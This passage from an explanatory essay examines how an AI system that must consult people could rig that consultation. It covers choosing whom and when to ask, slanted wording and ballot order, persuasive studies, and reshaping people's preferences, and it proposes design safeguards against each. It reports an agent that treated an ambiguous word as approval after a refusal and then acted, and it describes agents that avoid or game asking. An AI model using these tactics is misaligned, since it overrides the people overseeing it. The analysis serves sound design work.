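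In the third set-up, the agent visits the father only because he is closer. This does no harm when the parents would agree, but when they would disagree, the agent pursues the wrong goal and scores −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45. The comparison agent walks two steps further and averages 5.0.

These results show that an ordinary training method is enough to produce pointless asking, refusal to ask and convenient selection of whom to ask, even when the agent cannot deceive or persuade anyone. How often a practical system would behave this way remains unknown, because the experiment supplied the prior in each case and made the easy goal ten times as valuable as the hard one.

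### Stopping at a favourable moment

A system that has to consult a particular panel may still be able to decide when the panel votes. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, model a leader and a decision-maker who have different preferences and both see all the evidence as it arrives. The leader can influence the decision only by choosing whether to let in more evidence or stop. A committee chair can do this by calling a vote when the discussion favors the outcome they want, and a president can do it by choosing the election date.

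The bus example shows how powerful this can be. Suppose the panel starts 40 per cent confident that frequent service is better for the town. It votes for the plan it thinks more likely to be better, and for frequent service if it thinks the two equally likely to be better. If it heard all the evidence, it would learn the truth and would choose frequent service with probability 0.40. The planner instead releases accurate evidence a little at a time. It calls the vote as soon as the panel's confidence in frequent service reaches 50 per cent, and otherwise continues until the panel is practically certain that wide coverage is better.

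Accurate evidence cannot move a rational panel's confidence in a predictable direction, so its final confidence must still average 40 per cent. If the panel always ends at either 50 per cent or close to zero, it must end at 50 per cent about eight times in ten. The probability of frequent service therefore doubles to 0.80. This is as high as with the hand-picked panel of main-road riders, although nobody hand-picked this panel or withheld a document from it.

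The panel may understand all this and still be unable to correct for it. Brocas and Carrillo point out that a decision-maker learns nothing from a leader's decision to stop gathering evidence, because the leader knows no more than she does about what the next piece would show. The leader's advantage shrinks if the decision-maker can gather evidence too. It is then proportional to her cost of doing so, and disappears if that cost is zero. A council could apply this by making it easy for the panel to call for more evidence and letting it decide when to vote.

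The planner can also exploit timing by asking again. Suppose each new neutral panel has a 0.40 chance of choosing frequent service, independently of the others, and the planner may keep convening panels until one does. With up to three panels, its chance of getting that choice is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, and with up to five it is about 0.92. If convening more panels carries no penalty, the planner's expected score rises from 6.4 with one panel to 8.7 with up to three and 9.5 with up to five, even though every panel would pass a test for bias.

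### The case for letting the system choose

Research on learning from several human teachers mostly recommends giving the system more choice, because some people's answers are more useful than others'. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, developed a method that queries whichever teacher should improve its estimate of the reward most. They assume that a teacher prefers option A to option B with probability

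1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>))),

where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the options' rewards and *β* measures how reliably the teacher picks the better one.

A less reliable teacher can be more informative than a more reliable one. A teacher with *β* = 50 picks A almost every time, whether A is better by 0.5 or by 3, so the answers show which option is better but not by how much. A teacher with *β* = 1 picks A about 62 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 95 per cent when it is 3, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. Barnett and colleagues found that their method did better than always asking the most reliable teacher.

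*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) extended this to a system that also decides when to ask. In one test, the system recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors about which kinds of paper were relevant. Over 20 versions of the task, each run 25 times for 1,000 steps, a system that chose its professor earned more reward than one assigned a professor at random, which typically failed to identify the best conference.

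That gap roughly indicates how much worse the results can be when the professor is chosen at random. It is probably a high estimate, because one of the three professors answered entirely at random and another was barely better, so two draws in three produced almost nothing useful. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also reports better results from choosing both the conversations and the teachers than from choosing either alone or selecting at random.

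But Barnett et al. and Freedman et al. assume that all teachers share one true reward function and differ only in how well they judge it. The learner's choice of teacher can then affect how quickly it learns, but not which reward function it is trying to learn. Freedman et al. acknowledge that people's values can differ, and leave the problem of combining them to social choice theory. If a bus planner made the same assumption about a divided town, it might treat residents of the outlying streets as poor judges of a shared interest when they actually have a different interest, and consult them less for reasons that would look entirely technical.

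Another approach is to reward the system for predicting everyone's answers. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both questions and respondents to reduce its uncertainty about a whole group. It sorts people into clusters with similar expected answers, asks the person at the centre of each cluster, and predicts everyone else's answers. On data from a US election survey, with 10 per cent of people answering each round, its predictions were 17.1 per cent more accurate than the best alternative's after one round and 12.6 per cent more accurate after four. Part of that gain comes from how the system fills in missing answers, so the figures do not measure the value of choosing respondents well.

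This system gains nothing from one verdict over another, so it lacks the bus planner's main reason to pick a friendly panel. But nine in ten people do not answer in a given round. If a council counted their predicted answers as votes, it would be relying on a model of its residents, who would have had no chance to give an answer the model didn't predict.

### Rules a designer can set

A random draw like the town clerk's works only if the system cannot ask for another one. If a coin toss decided which parent the child had to ask, and the parents disagreed, each career would have a probability of one half whatever the child did. However, a random draw gives up expertise, and a small panel may be lopsided by chance. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that picking the highest results from a larger sample can be better or worse for a decision-maker than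 sampling at random, depending on how the data are distributed. Even with a random draw, the planner could influence who turns up, so the designer should also fix the venue and the reminders, and compare the people who answered with the people drawn.

Someone else should also hold the address list, so that the system cannot leave people out. But the holder may be slow to add a new estate, or may have an interest in the verdict, and the system may be the only party that notices a gap. The system could report missing names to the holder, who should then check every district for gaps. Otherwise, a planner could select its panel by reporting only the main-road riders who are missing.

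Fixed dates prevent the system from waiting for a favourable week. But they also stop it from asking when something urgent comes up, and people must answer when there may be little to discuss. A planner that knows the panel meets in June can still run an unusually good main-road service in May. Choosing the date at random and announcing it late would make that harder, but would also give respondents less time to prepare. For urgent questions, the designer could list in advance the events that trigger an extra consultation, and let someone other than the system declare that one has occurred.

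A rule against repeating a poll until it gives the desired answer must also cover informal polls. Otherwise the planner can try its proposal on several groups and call the official vote only when the result looks promising. Pooling the answers from every poll is better than counting only the latest, but the planner can still stop while the running total is in its favour, so the designer also has to fix the number of polls. A strict limit may leave no chance to correct a misunderstanding or consider a new fact. Respondents or an independent official could therefore have the right to reopen a question that the planner cannot.

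The child's problem in the third grid set-up is that the first answer settles the goal. A rule for disagreement, such as "the mother's answer counts", makes the goal a fact about the environment and the process uninfluenceable. In the grid, the rule lowers the child's score by 0.2 points because it requires two more steps. In a town, it takes more effort, because somebody has to decide in advance whose views prevail or how to combine them. If the system can persuade as well as ask, the rule also means that it needs to persuade only the mother.

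Finally, a penalty for not asking has to be larger than what the system gains by staying uncertain. In the second grid set-up, the agent could get 4.9 by avoiding both parents and 0.7 by visiting the father, so only a penalty above 4.2 would make it ask. A large penalty leads to needless questions and still lets the system choose whom to ask. The system could also avoid the penalty by asking a token question, unless the designer defines what counts as asking.

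Making it easier to ask can have some of the same effect. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can keep looking for an answer after asking a person, and withdraw the question if they find one. An agent that must stop looking once it asks tends to postpone asking. Allowing withdrawal can make it ask sooner and reduce the total cost, although people may then have to answer more questions. When the consultation is meant as a safeguard, a planner could also withdraw the question because early replies were going against it, so the right to withdraw should end before the first reply arrives.

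### If people can change the rules later

All of these rules work by settling something before the system can affect it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore get a great deal right in advance. Even "asking" and "parent" need exact definitions, which Armstrong and colleagues leave outside the scope of their paper.

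This is awkward for a consultation requirement, whose purpose is to let people correct mistakes that designers did not foresee, including mistakes in the consultation itself. Suppose the panel votes for wide coverage in March, and in May the council learns that the draw missed everyone who works nights. If the council can order a new vote, the planner gains by finding faults in any panel that votes for wide coverage and keeping quiet about faults in the others. If it can't, the vote stands even though the panel was badly drawn.

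An uninfluenceable process can still allow some later changes. If the council fixed in advance what would count as a fault and how it would learn of one, and the planner could affect neither, a new vote would be part of the procedure. For instance, an independent auditor could check every panel for the same list of faults, whichever way the panel voted. But a fault nobody had thought to list would require a change to the rules, and the planner could gain by influencing whoever had the power to make that change. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether there are compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" and also easier to modify while the system runs.

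## Writing the question and the supporting information

Suppose the council has settled who sits on the panel and when it votes, but the bus planner still writes the question and the accompanying leaflet. Slanted wording already helped the planner in the original example. It may also choose which plans go on the ballot, the order of the votes, what the panel learns beforehand and how to interpret an unclear reply. Some of these methods work even on careful people who are told nothing false.

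### Wording

Survey researchers have known for more than eighty years that the wording of a question affects the answers. In a 1941 experiment, Rugg compared questions about "allowing" something with questions about "forbidding" it. People are more willing to say no to allowing something than yes to forbidding it, although the two answers amount to the same policy.

For *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychological experiments with 36 separate samples, 6,344 people in all. The 13 included three experiments on wording: Rugg's, one that described the same outcomes as gains or as losses, and one that offered a low or a high range of answers. All three wording effects were among the ten effects that replicated consistently. The exceptions concerned imagined contact with other groups and exposure to flags or money. It generally made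 little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory.

People also tend to answer "true" or "agree" rather than the opposite, as *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* describes. YouGov, a polling company, reports the argument that this tendency inflates support most among people who know little about a topic or have no firm view. A planner that asked "Do you agree that main-road buses should run more often?" would therefore gain the most extra support from residents who had never thought about it.

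A question can also name a benefit and leave out the drawbacks. In a January 2003 survey by Pew Research Center, 68 per cent favoured "taking military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule". The wording gives a purpose but mentions no casualties or expense. Pew uses it as an example of how differences in wording can significantly affect answers.

An AI system can look for such effects by trial and error. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares this to picking the draft from a team of speechwriters that should work best on the audience. A planner with records of past polls could choose the wording of its questions the same way, without any notion of what makes a question slanted.

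### Which options, and in what order

Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, writes that AI assistants steer people by deciding which options to present and in what order. His example is an assistant that helps a customer find a restaurant by asking about meat or fish, formality and budget. The customer still makes the final choice, but from a list that the assistant's questions have narrowed.

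This power is easy to calculate when the panel votes. Suppose three members are choosing between frequent service, wide coverage, and minibuses that residents book by phone.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Wide coverage | Frequent service | Minibuses |
| Ben | Frequent service | Minibuses | Wide coverage |
| Cara | Minibuses | Wide coverage | Frequent service |

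Ada and Cara prefer wide coverage to frequent service. Ada and Ben prefer frequent service to minibuses, and Ben and Cara prefer minibuses to wide coverage. The majorities form a cycle, so whichever plan wins, two of the three members would have preferred one of the others.

If the vote is only between the original two plans, frequent service loses to wide coverage by two votes to one. The planner can make frequent service win by adding the minibuses and holding two votes. The minibuses beat wide coverage in the first vote, and frequent service beats the minibuses in the second.

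| First vote | Plan that enters at the second vote | Winner if members vote for the plan they prefer | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide coverage v minibuses | Frequent service | Frequent service | Wide coverage |
| Frequent service v wide coverage | Minibuses | Minibuses | Frequent service |
| Frequent service v minibuses | Wide coverage | Wide coverage | Minibuses |

The last column assumes that members know one another's rankings and think about the second vote during the first. In the middle row, Ada prefers wide coverage but can see that it would lose to the minibuses, her last choice, so she votes for frequent service, which wins both rounds. When members look ahead, a different order suits the planner, but the order still decides the result.

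This trick works only if the council's preferences form a cycle, because a plan that would beat each of the others head to head wins in any voting order. When there is a cycle, letting members rank all three plans at once does not solve the problem, because the council still needs a rule for choosing the winner. The planner should have no say in that rule.

The planner also has to know, or guess, what the members want. Banchio argues that a system without this knowledge does better if it varies the order of its questions and recommendations. A waiter who always suggests the most expensive dish will persuade some customers and lose the rest. Varying the order can therefore be part of the steering, and an auditor should not take it as proof of fairness.

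Order matters within a single question too. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. The planner's recommendation could therefore get more votes if a leaflet opens with it than if the same leaflet ends with it.

### How an honest study can win a vote

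If the panel knows that the planner counted the streets that would lose their buses, and the leaflet leaves out the count, the panel can assume the worst. The planner avoids that suspicion by never counting those streets, so choosing what to investigate is a safer way for it to steer the panel than withholding what it has found.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much someone can influence a decision by choosing what evidence to gather. In its example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full result honestly to a judge. The same numbers can be used for a panel that must approve or refuse a plan for frequent bus service. The panel starts with a probability of 0.3 that the plan is good for the town, and approves it if that probability reaches 0.5. The planner wants approval whether the plan is good or bad.

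Without a study, the panel refuses. A study that always reveals the truth wins approval 30 per cent of the time. The planner can do better with a study that always gives a good plan a favourable result and gives a bad plan one with probability *q*. After a favourable result, the probability that the plan is good is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

For this to be at least 0.5, 0.7*q* can be no more than 0.3, so *q* can be no more than 3/7. The planner chooses exactly 3/7, and the probability of a favourable result is

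0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Out of 100 such plans, all 30 good ones pass, and so do 30 bad ones. The panel approves 60 plans when it knows that only 30 are good.

No other study gives the planner a higher chance of approval from a rational panel. As with the well-timed vote, the panel's confidence must on average stay where it started, here at 0.3. Let *a* be the probability of approval. The panel approves only when its confidence is at least 0.5, so its average confidence is at least 0.5*a*. Therefore 0.5*a* ≤ 0.3, and *a* is at most 0.6. Here the planner influences the panel through the design of the study and doesn't need to control the timing of the vote.

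Even if the panel knows exactly how the study works and why the planner chose it, it still approves the plan after a favourable result, because that result does make the plan more likely to be good. But the study leaves the panel no better off. If the panel refused every plan without any evidence, it would be right about the 70 bad ones. With the study, it is right about the 30 good plans it approves and the 40 bad plans it refuses, also 70 in total. A fully revealing study would have made it right every time.

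The prosecutor designs the study by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. A bus planner might decide where and when to try out a service. On a busy road in term time, a good service would certainly fill the buses, but so would some bad ones.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader gains if the other side would not already choose what the persuader wants and if a slight change in the other side's beliefs would not alter its choice. Many yes-or-no votes meet both conditions.

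The planner needs to know the panel well. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows how often the court convicts but not how likely guilt was to begin with. In the bus example, if the panel's initial confidence is 0.25 instead of 0.3, a favourable result from the same study raises it only to about 0.44, and the panel refuses every time. A planner that is unsure of the panel has to commission a more revealing study to be safe.

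A stricter panel also gets a better study. If it approves a plan only when the probability that the plan is good reaches 0.75, the planner can win approval at most 0.3/0.75, or 40 per cent, of the time. But strictness does not eliminate the planner's gain. Robertson finds that a prosecutor can still benefit when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion. And when no good study is available, a strict panel will turn down plans that are probably good.

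The study can persuade the panel partly because its results are reported honestly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses official reports that a leader can sometimes replace with a message of her own. If the panel knows that the planner can do this more than three times in seven, no report will win approval, because too many bad plans would come with a favourable one. A rule that the planner must publish every result in full is worth having, but it also makes it possible for the planner to steer the panel through the study.

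### How far AI can move people's answers

Kamenica and Gentzkow's panel is perfectly rational. Experiments with real people show that talking to an AI system can change their answers even when nobody wants it to. In a preliminary draft, *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 people to five versions of a survey on US immigration and tariffs. One version had only multiple-choice questions, and another added a written "why?" question. In the other three, an AI interviewer asked about people's reasons before the multiple-choice questions, after them or in place of them. The interviewer was instructed not to ask leading questions.

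People who talked to an AI interviewer before answering were more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 0.57). Their answers on tariffs showed no such shift. This group also read a sentence inviting them to sum up their thoughts, and there was no comparison group that wrote out its reasons without an AI interviewer before answering, so the shift may come partly from being made to reflect.

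Other participants answered the questions, talked to the interviewer, and then answered them again. The share who changed their answer was 13 percentage points higher on immigration and 8 points higher on tariffs than among people who had only the multiple-choice questions. Among people who got a written "why?" instead of the interviewer, the differences were 6 and 3 points, and the 3-point difference could be due to chance. The interviewer also pushed answers slightly towards the extremes, by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs, on a scale from −3 to 3.

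An AI system instructed to persuade has a much larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

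| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

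Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

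The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people seemed largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. A council that asks its planner for more information may therefore get more persuasion, and the panel may be no better informed.

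Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this fading offers little protection if the panel votes straight after the conversation.

These experiments measure how much AI can change people's answers when someone tells it to persuade them. They do not show that a system whose score depended on a panel's verdict would try to persuade the panel. The participants had also chosen to take part in online studies, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is longer than most residents spend on a bus leaflet.

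### Reading the reply

Even a fair question can produce an unclear answer. Suppose 100 residents reply in writing. Forty choose frequent service, 45 choose wide coverage, and 15 write that frequent service is fine if the estates keep a bus. Frequent service wins 55 to 45 if the planner counts those 15 as approval and loses 60 to 40 if it counts them as refusal.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a real case in which an AI agent in a university laboratory misread the lead researcher as giving approval. The agent had recommended a change to its own system, and the researcher had decided against it. Six hours later, they discussed it again, and the researcher used a word that could mean either "keep talking" or "go ahead". The agent replied that it had approval and began without waiting for an answer. It then took several further steps, some with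 wider consequences, without asking again.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that speeds up programs for graphics processors. The agent asked its supervisor 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. An automatic check of the goal also sent the agent back to work 59 times. Oliaro and colleagues conclude that such agents "seek closure".

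Neither case shows that an incentive affected the agent's behavior. The laboratory agent had conflicting instructions, one to ask first when uncertain and another to be resourceful before asking, and nobody established that it gained by reading the word as consent. The coding agent's questions come from a single project. People often need an option to stop, and Oliaro and colleagues did not test whether the agent scored higher when its supervisor chose to stop. But designers can see in both cases where an incentive could affect an agent's behavior.

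### What a designer can fix in advance

A fixed template prevents the planner from choosing the wording. It might describe each plan by the same two measures, waiting time and number of streets served, and list the plans in random order. A template also makes polls comparable. Pew Research Center advises keeping a question's wording the same, and its place in the questionnaire similar, when measuring change over time.

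The council should enforce the template in software, not just instruct the system to follow it. In the study by Austin and colleagues, about half of the AI interviews broke some rule in the instructions. Nearly all of those included questions that combined two questions in one. This is usually harmless, but the template is meant to prevent even small deviations. Even so, a template can't cover every question, and a planner with several templates can still pick the one that suits it.

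When no template fits a question, someone other than the planner can write it. The writer's pay or score must not depend on the verdict. The writer also needs independent access to the facts, because otherwise the planner can slant the question by slanting what it tells the writer. This takes time, and an outsider may miss a technical point that the planner would have seen.

Opposing briefs give the panel a case for each side, and in the example of the honest study they can work very well. A favourable result from the planner's study leaves the panel's confidence at exactly 0.5, so any small doubt will lose the vote. An opponent could commission a second study that nearly always lowers the panel's confidence slightly and rarely clears the plan. More generally, if the planner's study brings the panel's confidence to some level *m* of at least 0.5, a suitable second study can hold the probability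 of approval down to about 2*m* − 1. This is never more than *m*, and *m* averages 0.3 over all the results of the planner's study, so the planner can expect approval at most 30 per cent of the time, and that often only with a study that reveals the truth.

That result assumes an opponent who can commission any honest study at no cost. Residents of the outlying streets may have neither the money nor the data, so the council would have to pay for their brief. It should also give both briefs the same word limit, because the volume of claims mattered so much in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If residents can question the planner directly, the limit should cover those conversations too.

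Split wording means randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the question. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, urge psychologists to use several versions of their material, because results from a single version may not carry over to others. RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, describes a Pew question on health insurance that put two explanatory statements in random order. A council can do the same and test the difference in answers for statistical significance. Someone other than the planner has to write the versions, or the planner could slant them all the same way. Splitting a small panel also leaves few answers to each version, so the test may miss a real difference.

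An explicit "none of these" option lets the panel reject a bad set of choices. The council has to decide beforehand what happens if that option wins. If the present network then stays in place and scores well for the planner, the planner gains by offering poor alternatives. Having someone else choose the new options removes that advantage but delays the decision.

When a reply is unclear, the system should state exactly what it proposes to do and wait for an explicit yes, treating silence as no. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that an earlier refusal remain in force as a constraint the agent cannot override, and that the agent get fresh authorisation before each step that needs greater powers. The system must also apply the same test for clarity to both answers, because if it accepts every vague yes and queries every vague no, it gets a second chance only when the answer goes against its proposal.

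Too many confirmations also do harm. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It makes sense to ask for confirmation only when an action is consequential or a reply is ambiguous. Panel members could also write down their own views before they see the planner's recommendation, which would take a few minutes but reduce its influence on them.

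### If no wording is neutral

Pew Research Center's *Methods 101* (2018) warns that clear, neutral questions are much harder to write than they seem. One could conclude that if every wording sways people a little, the planner's wording is no worse than anyone else's.

A designer can remove the planner's influence without making the wording perfectly neutral, as long as the wording does not depend on which answer scores higher. Suppose a template raises the vote for frequent service by three percentage points. It would still do so if the council changed its scoring to reward wide coverage, and because the template stays the same, residents can find the slant and ask for a correction. A planner that writes its own questions would reverse the slant as soon as the scoring changed, and would get better at slanting them as it learned more about the panel.

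The objection does show that independence isn't enough to make a question fair. Whoever writes the template has opinions too, and an unnoticed slant can favour the same residents for years. Sometimes two reasonable wordings produce opposite majorities, and then the panel may not have a settled view. The council should decide beforehand what to do in that case. It could keep the present network while the panel discusses the plans for longer, though this is awkward if the planner prefers the present network.

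## Which preferences count when the consultation changes them

Suppose the council consults the same residents' panel every spring for five years. In the first year, most members want wide coverage. The planner sends members a leaflet before each vote and runs trial services between votes, and by the fifth year most of them want frequent service. Every vote may have been fair, but the council told the planner to do what the panel wants, and what the panel wants has changed.

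A forum post, *static vs dynamic alignment*, distinguishes two readings of such an instruction. Someone who asks for the plant with the most flowers may mean one particular plant, or whichever plant fits the description. If a plant with twice as many flowers arrived, they would switch to it only on the second reading. "What the panel wants" could likewise mean wide coverage, because the panel wanted that when the council gave the instruction, or whatever the panel wants at any given time. On the first reading, the planner would disregard any later change in the panel's preferences, whereas on the second it could gain by causing one.

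### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has a single fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- *S*, the states the world can be in
- *Θ*, the cognitive states the person can be in
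- *A*, the actions the system can take
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a* turns world state *s* and cognitive state *θ* into *s*′ and *θ*′
- *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, a separate reward function for each cognitive state *θ*

A cognitive state is everything about a person that affects how they rate what the system does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues group these because current methods of learning rewards from people cannot reliably separate them. Such a method might infer from a beginner's blunders at chess that the beginner wants to lose. A change of reward function in this model may therefore reflect a change of values, a new belief or a bad mood.

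When a consultation can change a person's preferences, the same action can get a different rating from each version of the person, including versions who are not present when it happens. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The designer then has to choose which reward functions count. Recording the person's cognitive state as part of the world does not avoid this choice, because someone must still decide which version of the person rates each action.

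### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. The payoffs given below for doing nothing come from a second example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

| Who rates the action | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
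|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped being one. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designer scores each action by Bob's preferences at that moment. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points, because natural Bob rates it. Influenced Bob rates all the later ones. Over *n* steps, showing them every time scores

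−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100*n* − 200,

while doing nothing scores 10*n*. With two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. With three, influence wins by 100 to 30, and with ten by 800 to 100. The system has an incentive to turn Bob into someone he did not want to become, and its score comes entirely from his sincere approval.

One reply is that natural Bob should have objected more strongly. If he rated the first conspiracy theory at −10,000, a ten-step system would not influence him. But influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, and natural Bob would have to respond, and so on without end. Adding the two sets of ratings also assumes that a point from one version of Bob is worth as much as a point from the other.

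Another of the paper's examples shows how that assumption can go wrong. A person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points both before and after, yet a system scored moment by moment will influence them at every step but the last, because the influenced person rates both options higher. A council that scored its planner on yearly satisfaction surveys would create a similar incentive to change residents so that they give higher ratings for the same things.

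Scoring the system by Bob's initial preferences works well if he starts in his natural state, because the system then leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever, even though he would recover if the system did nothing. If he recovered by chance, the system would influence him again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking for his preferences again at intervals may not help, because once influenced, he will ask to stay as he is. A bus council would face the same problem if its founding vote followed a misleading campaign.

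### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count. In the third column, Bob starts in his natural state unless otherwise noted.

| Notion | Whose ratings count | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influences him, given at least three steps | Later approval can outweigh early objections |
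| Final reward | The person at the end | Influences him, even with one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves natural Bob alone, but keeps influenced Bob as he is | Can lock in distorted preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people develop further than they would have alone |
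| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out helpful influence, and sometimes any action at all |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves natural Bob alone, but keeps influenced Bob as he is | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom the designer picks | Depends on the version | Somebody must decide which version is right |
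| ParetoUD | Every version the system could bring about | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the rule most permissive of influence. In a one-step example, showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores 100, because he rates it after becoming a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing scores 10. The idea is still reasonable, since people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. A council that judged its planner by one survey at the end of a five-year contract would be using this rule.

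Anchoring the score to preferences the system did not cause can also fail. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI assistant scored by his initial preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate his life at −10 at every step. Myopic reward gives the same result, and so does natural shifts reward, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant's influence. All three also favour clickbait headlines, which please readers briefly and then leave them disillusioned. Under real-time reward, the assistant would leave Derek alone, but the same reward leads a system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

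These small invented cases prove that each notion can fail or become too cautious, but they don't show how often that would happen with real people. They also assume the designer knows every reward function and how each one changes. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the choice remains difficult even with full information.

Designers may already be choosing which preferences count without noticing. Training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time resembles real-time reward. The usual training of chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge a response after it has affected them. If each conversation turn counts as one step, it resembles myopic reward instead. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, and a real reward model probably mixes ratings from many people in many moods. Making a system plan less far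 ahead removes some incentives to influence people but not others.

### Influence that every version accepts

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. The letters stand for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every reward function the person could come to have rates the policy at least as high as inaction:

EU<sub>*θ*</sub>(*π*) ≥ EU<sub>*θ*</sub>(*π*<sub>noop</sub>) for every *θ* in *Θ*.

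Here EU<sub>*θ*</sub> is the expected total reward according to *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, *π* is the policy and *π*<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. The system picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the rest. Under this rule, the designer never has to compare one version's points with another's.

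Requiring that every version of a person prefer the AI's influence to being left alone can still permit useful influence. Suppose Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Whichever career Taylor takes up, Taylor will then prefer it to the other, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

The rule permits no conspiracy theories for Bob, because each one gives −100 instead of 10 by natural Bob's ratings, and no gain to influenced Bob can make up for that loss of 110. In four of the five examples in Carroll and colleagues' table, ParetoUD recommends inaction or the default content. The exception is Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version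 of Charlie accepts this, so it counts as unambiguously desirable. Yet his rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5, and Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

Invented ratings for the bus plans show two further difficulties.

| Plan | First-year views | Fifth-year views | Views after a scare campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present network | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Wide coverage | 8 | 5 | 2 |
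| Frequent service | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Assume that only the first two sets of views are possible. If inaction means keeping the present network, wide coverage passes and frequent service fails by one point. But a bus planner that literally did nothing would run no buses. If every version rated that at 0, both plans would pass, and the planner could choose frequent service. How strict the rule is therefore depends on the baseline, and the right baseline is open to dispute. Researchers who study how social media amplifies content have used a feed in date order, random recommendations and no platform at all as baselines.

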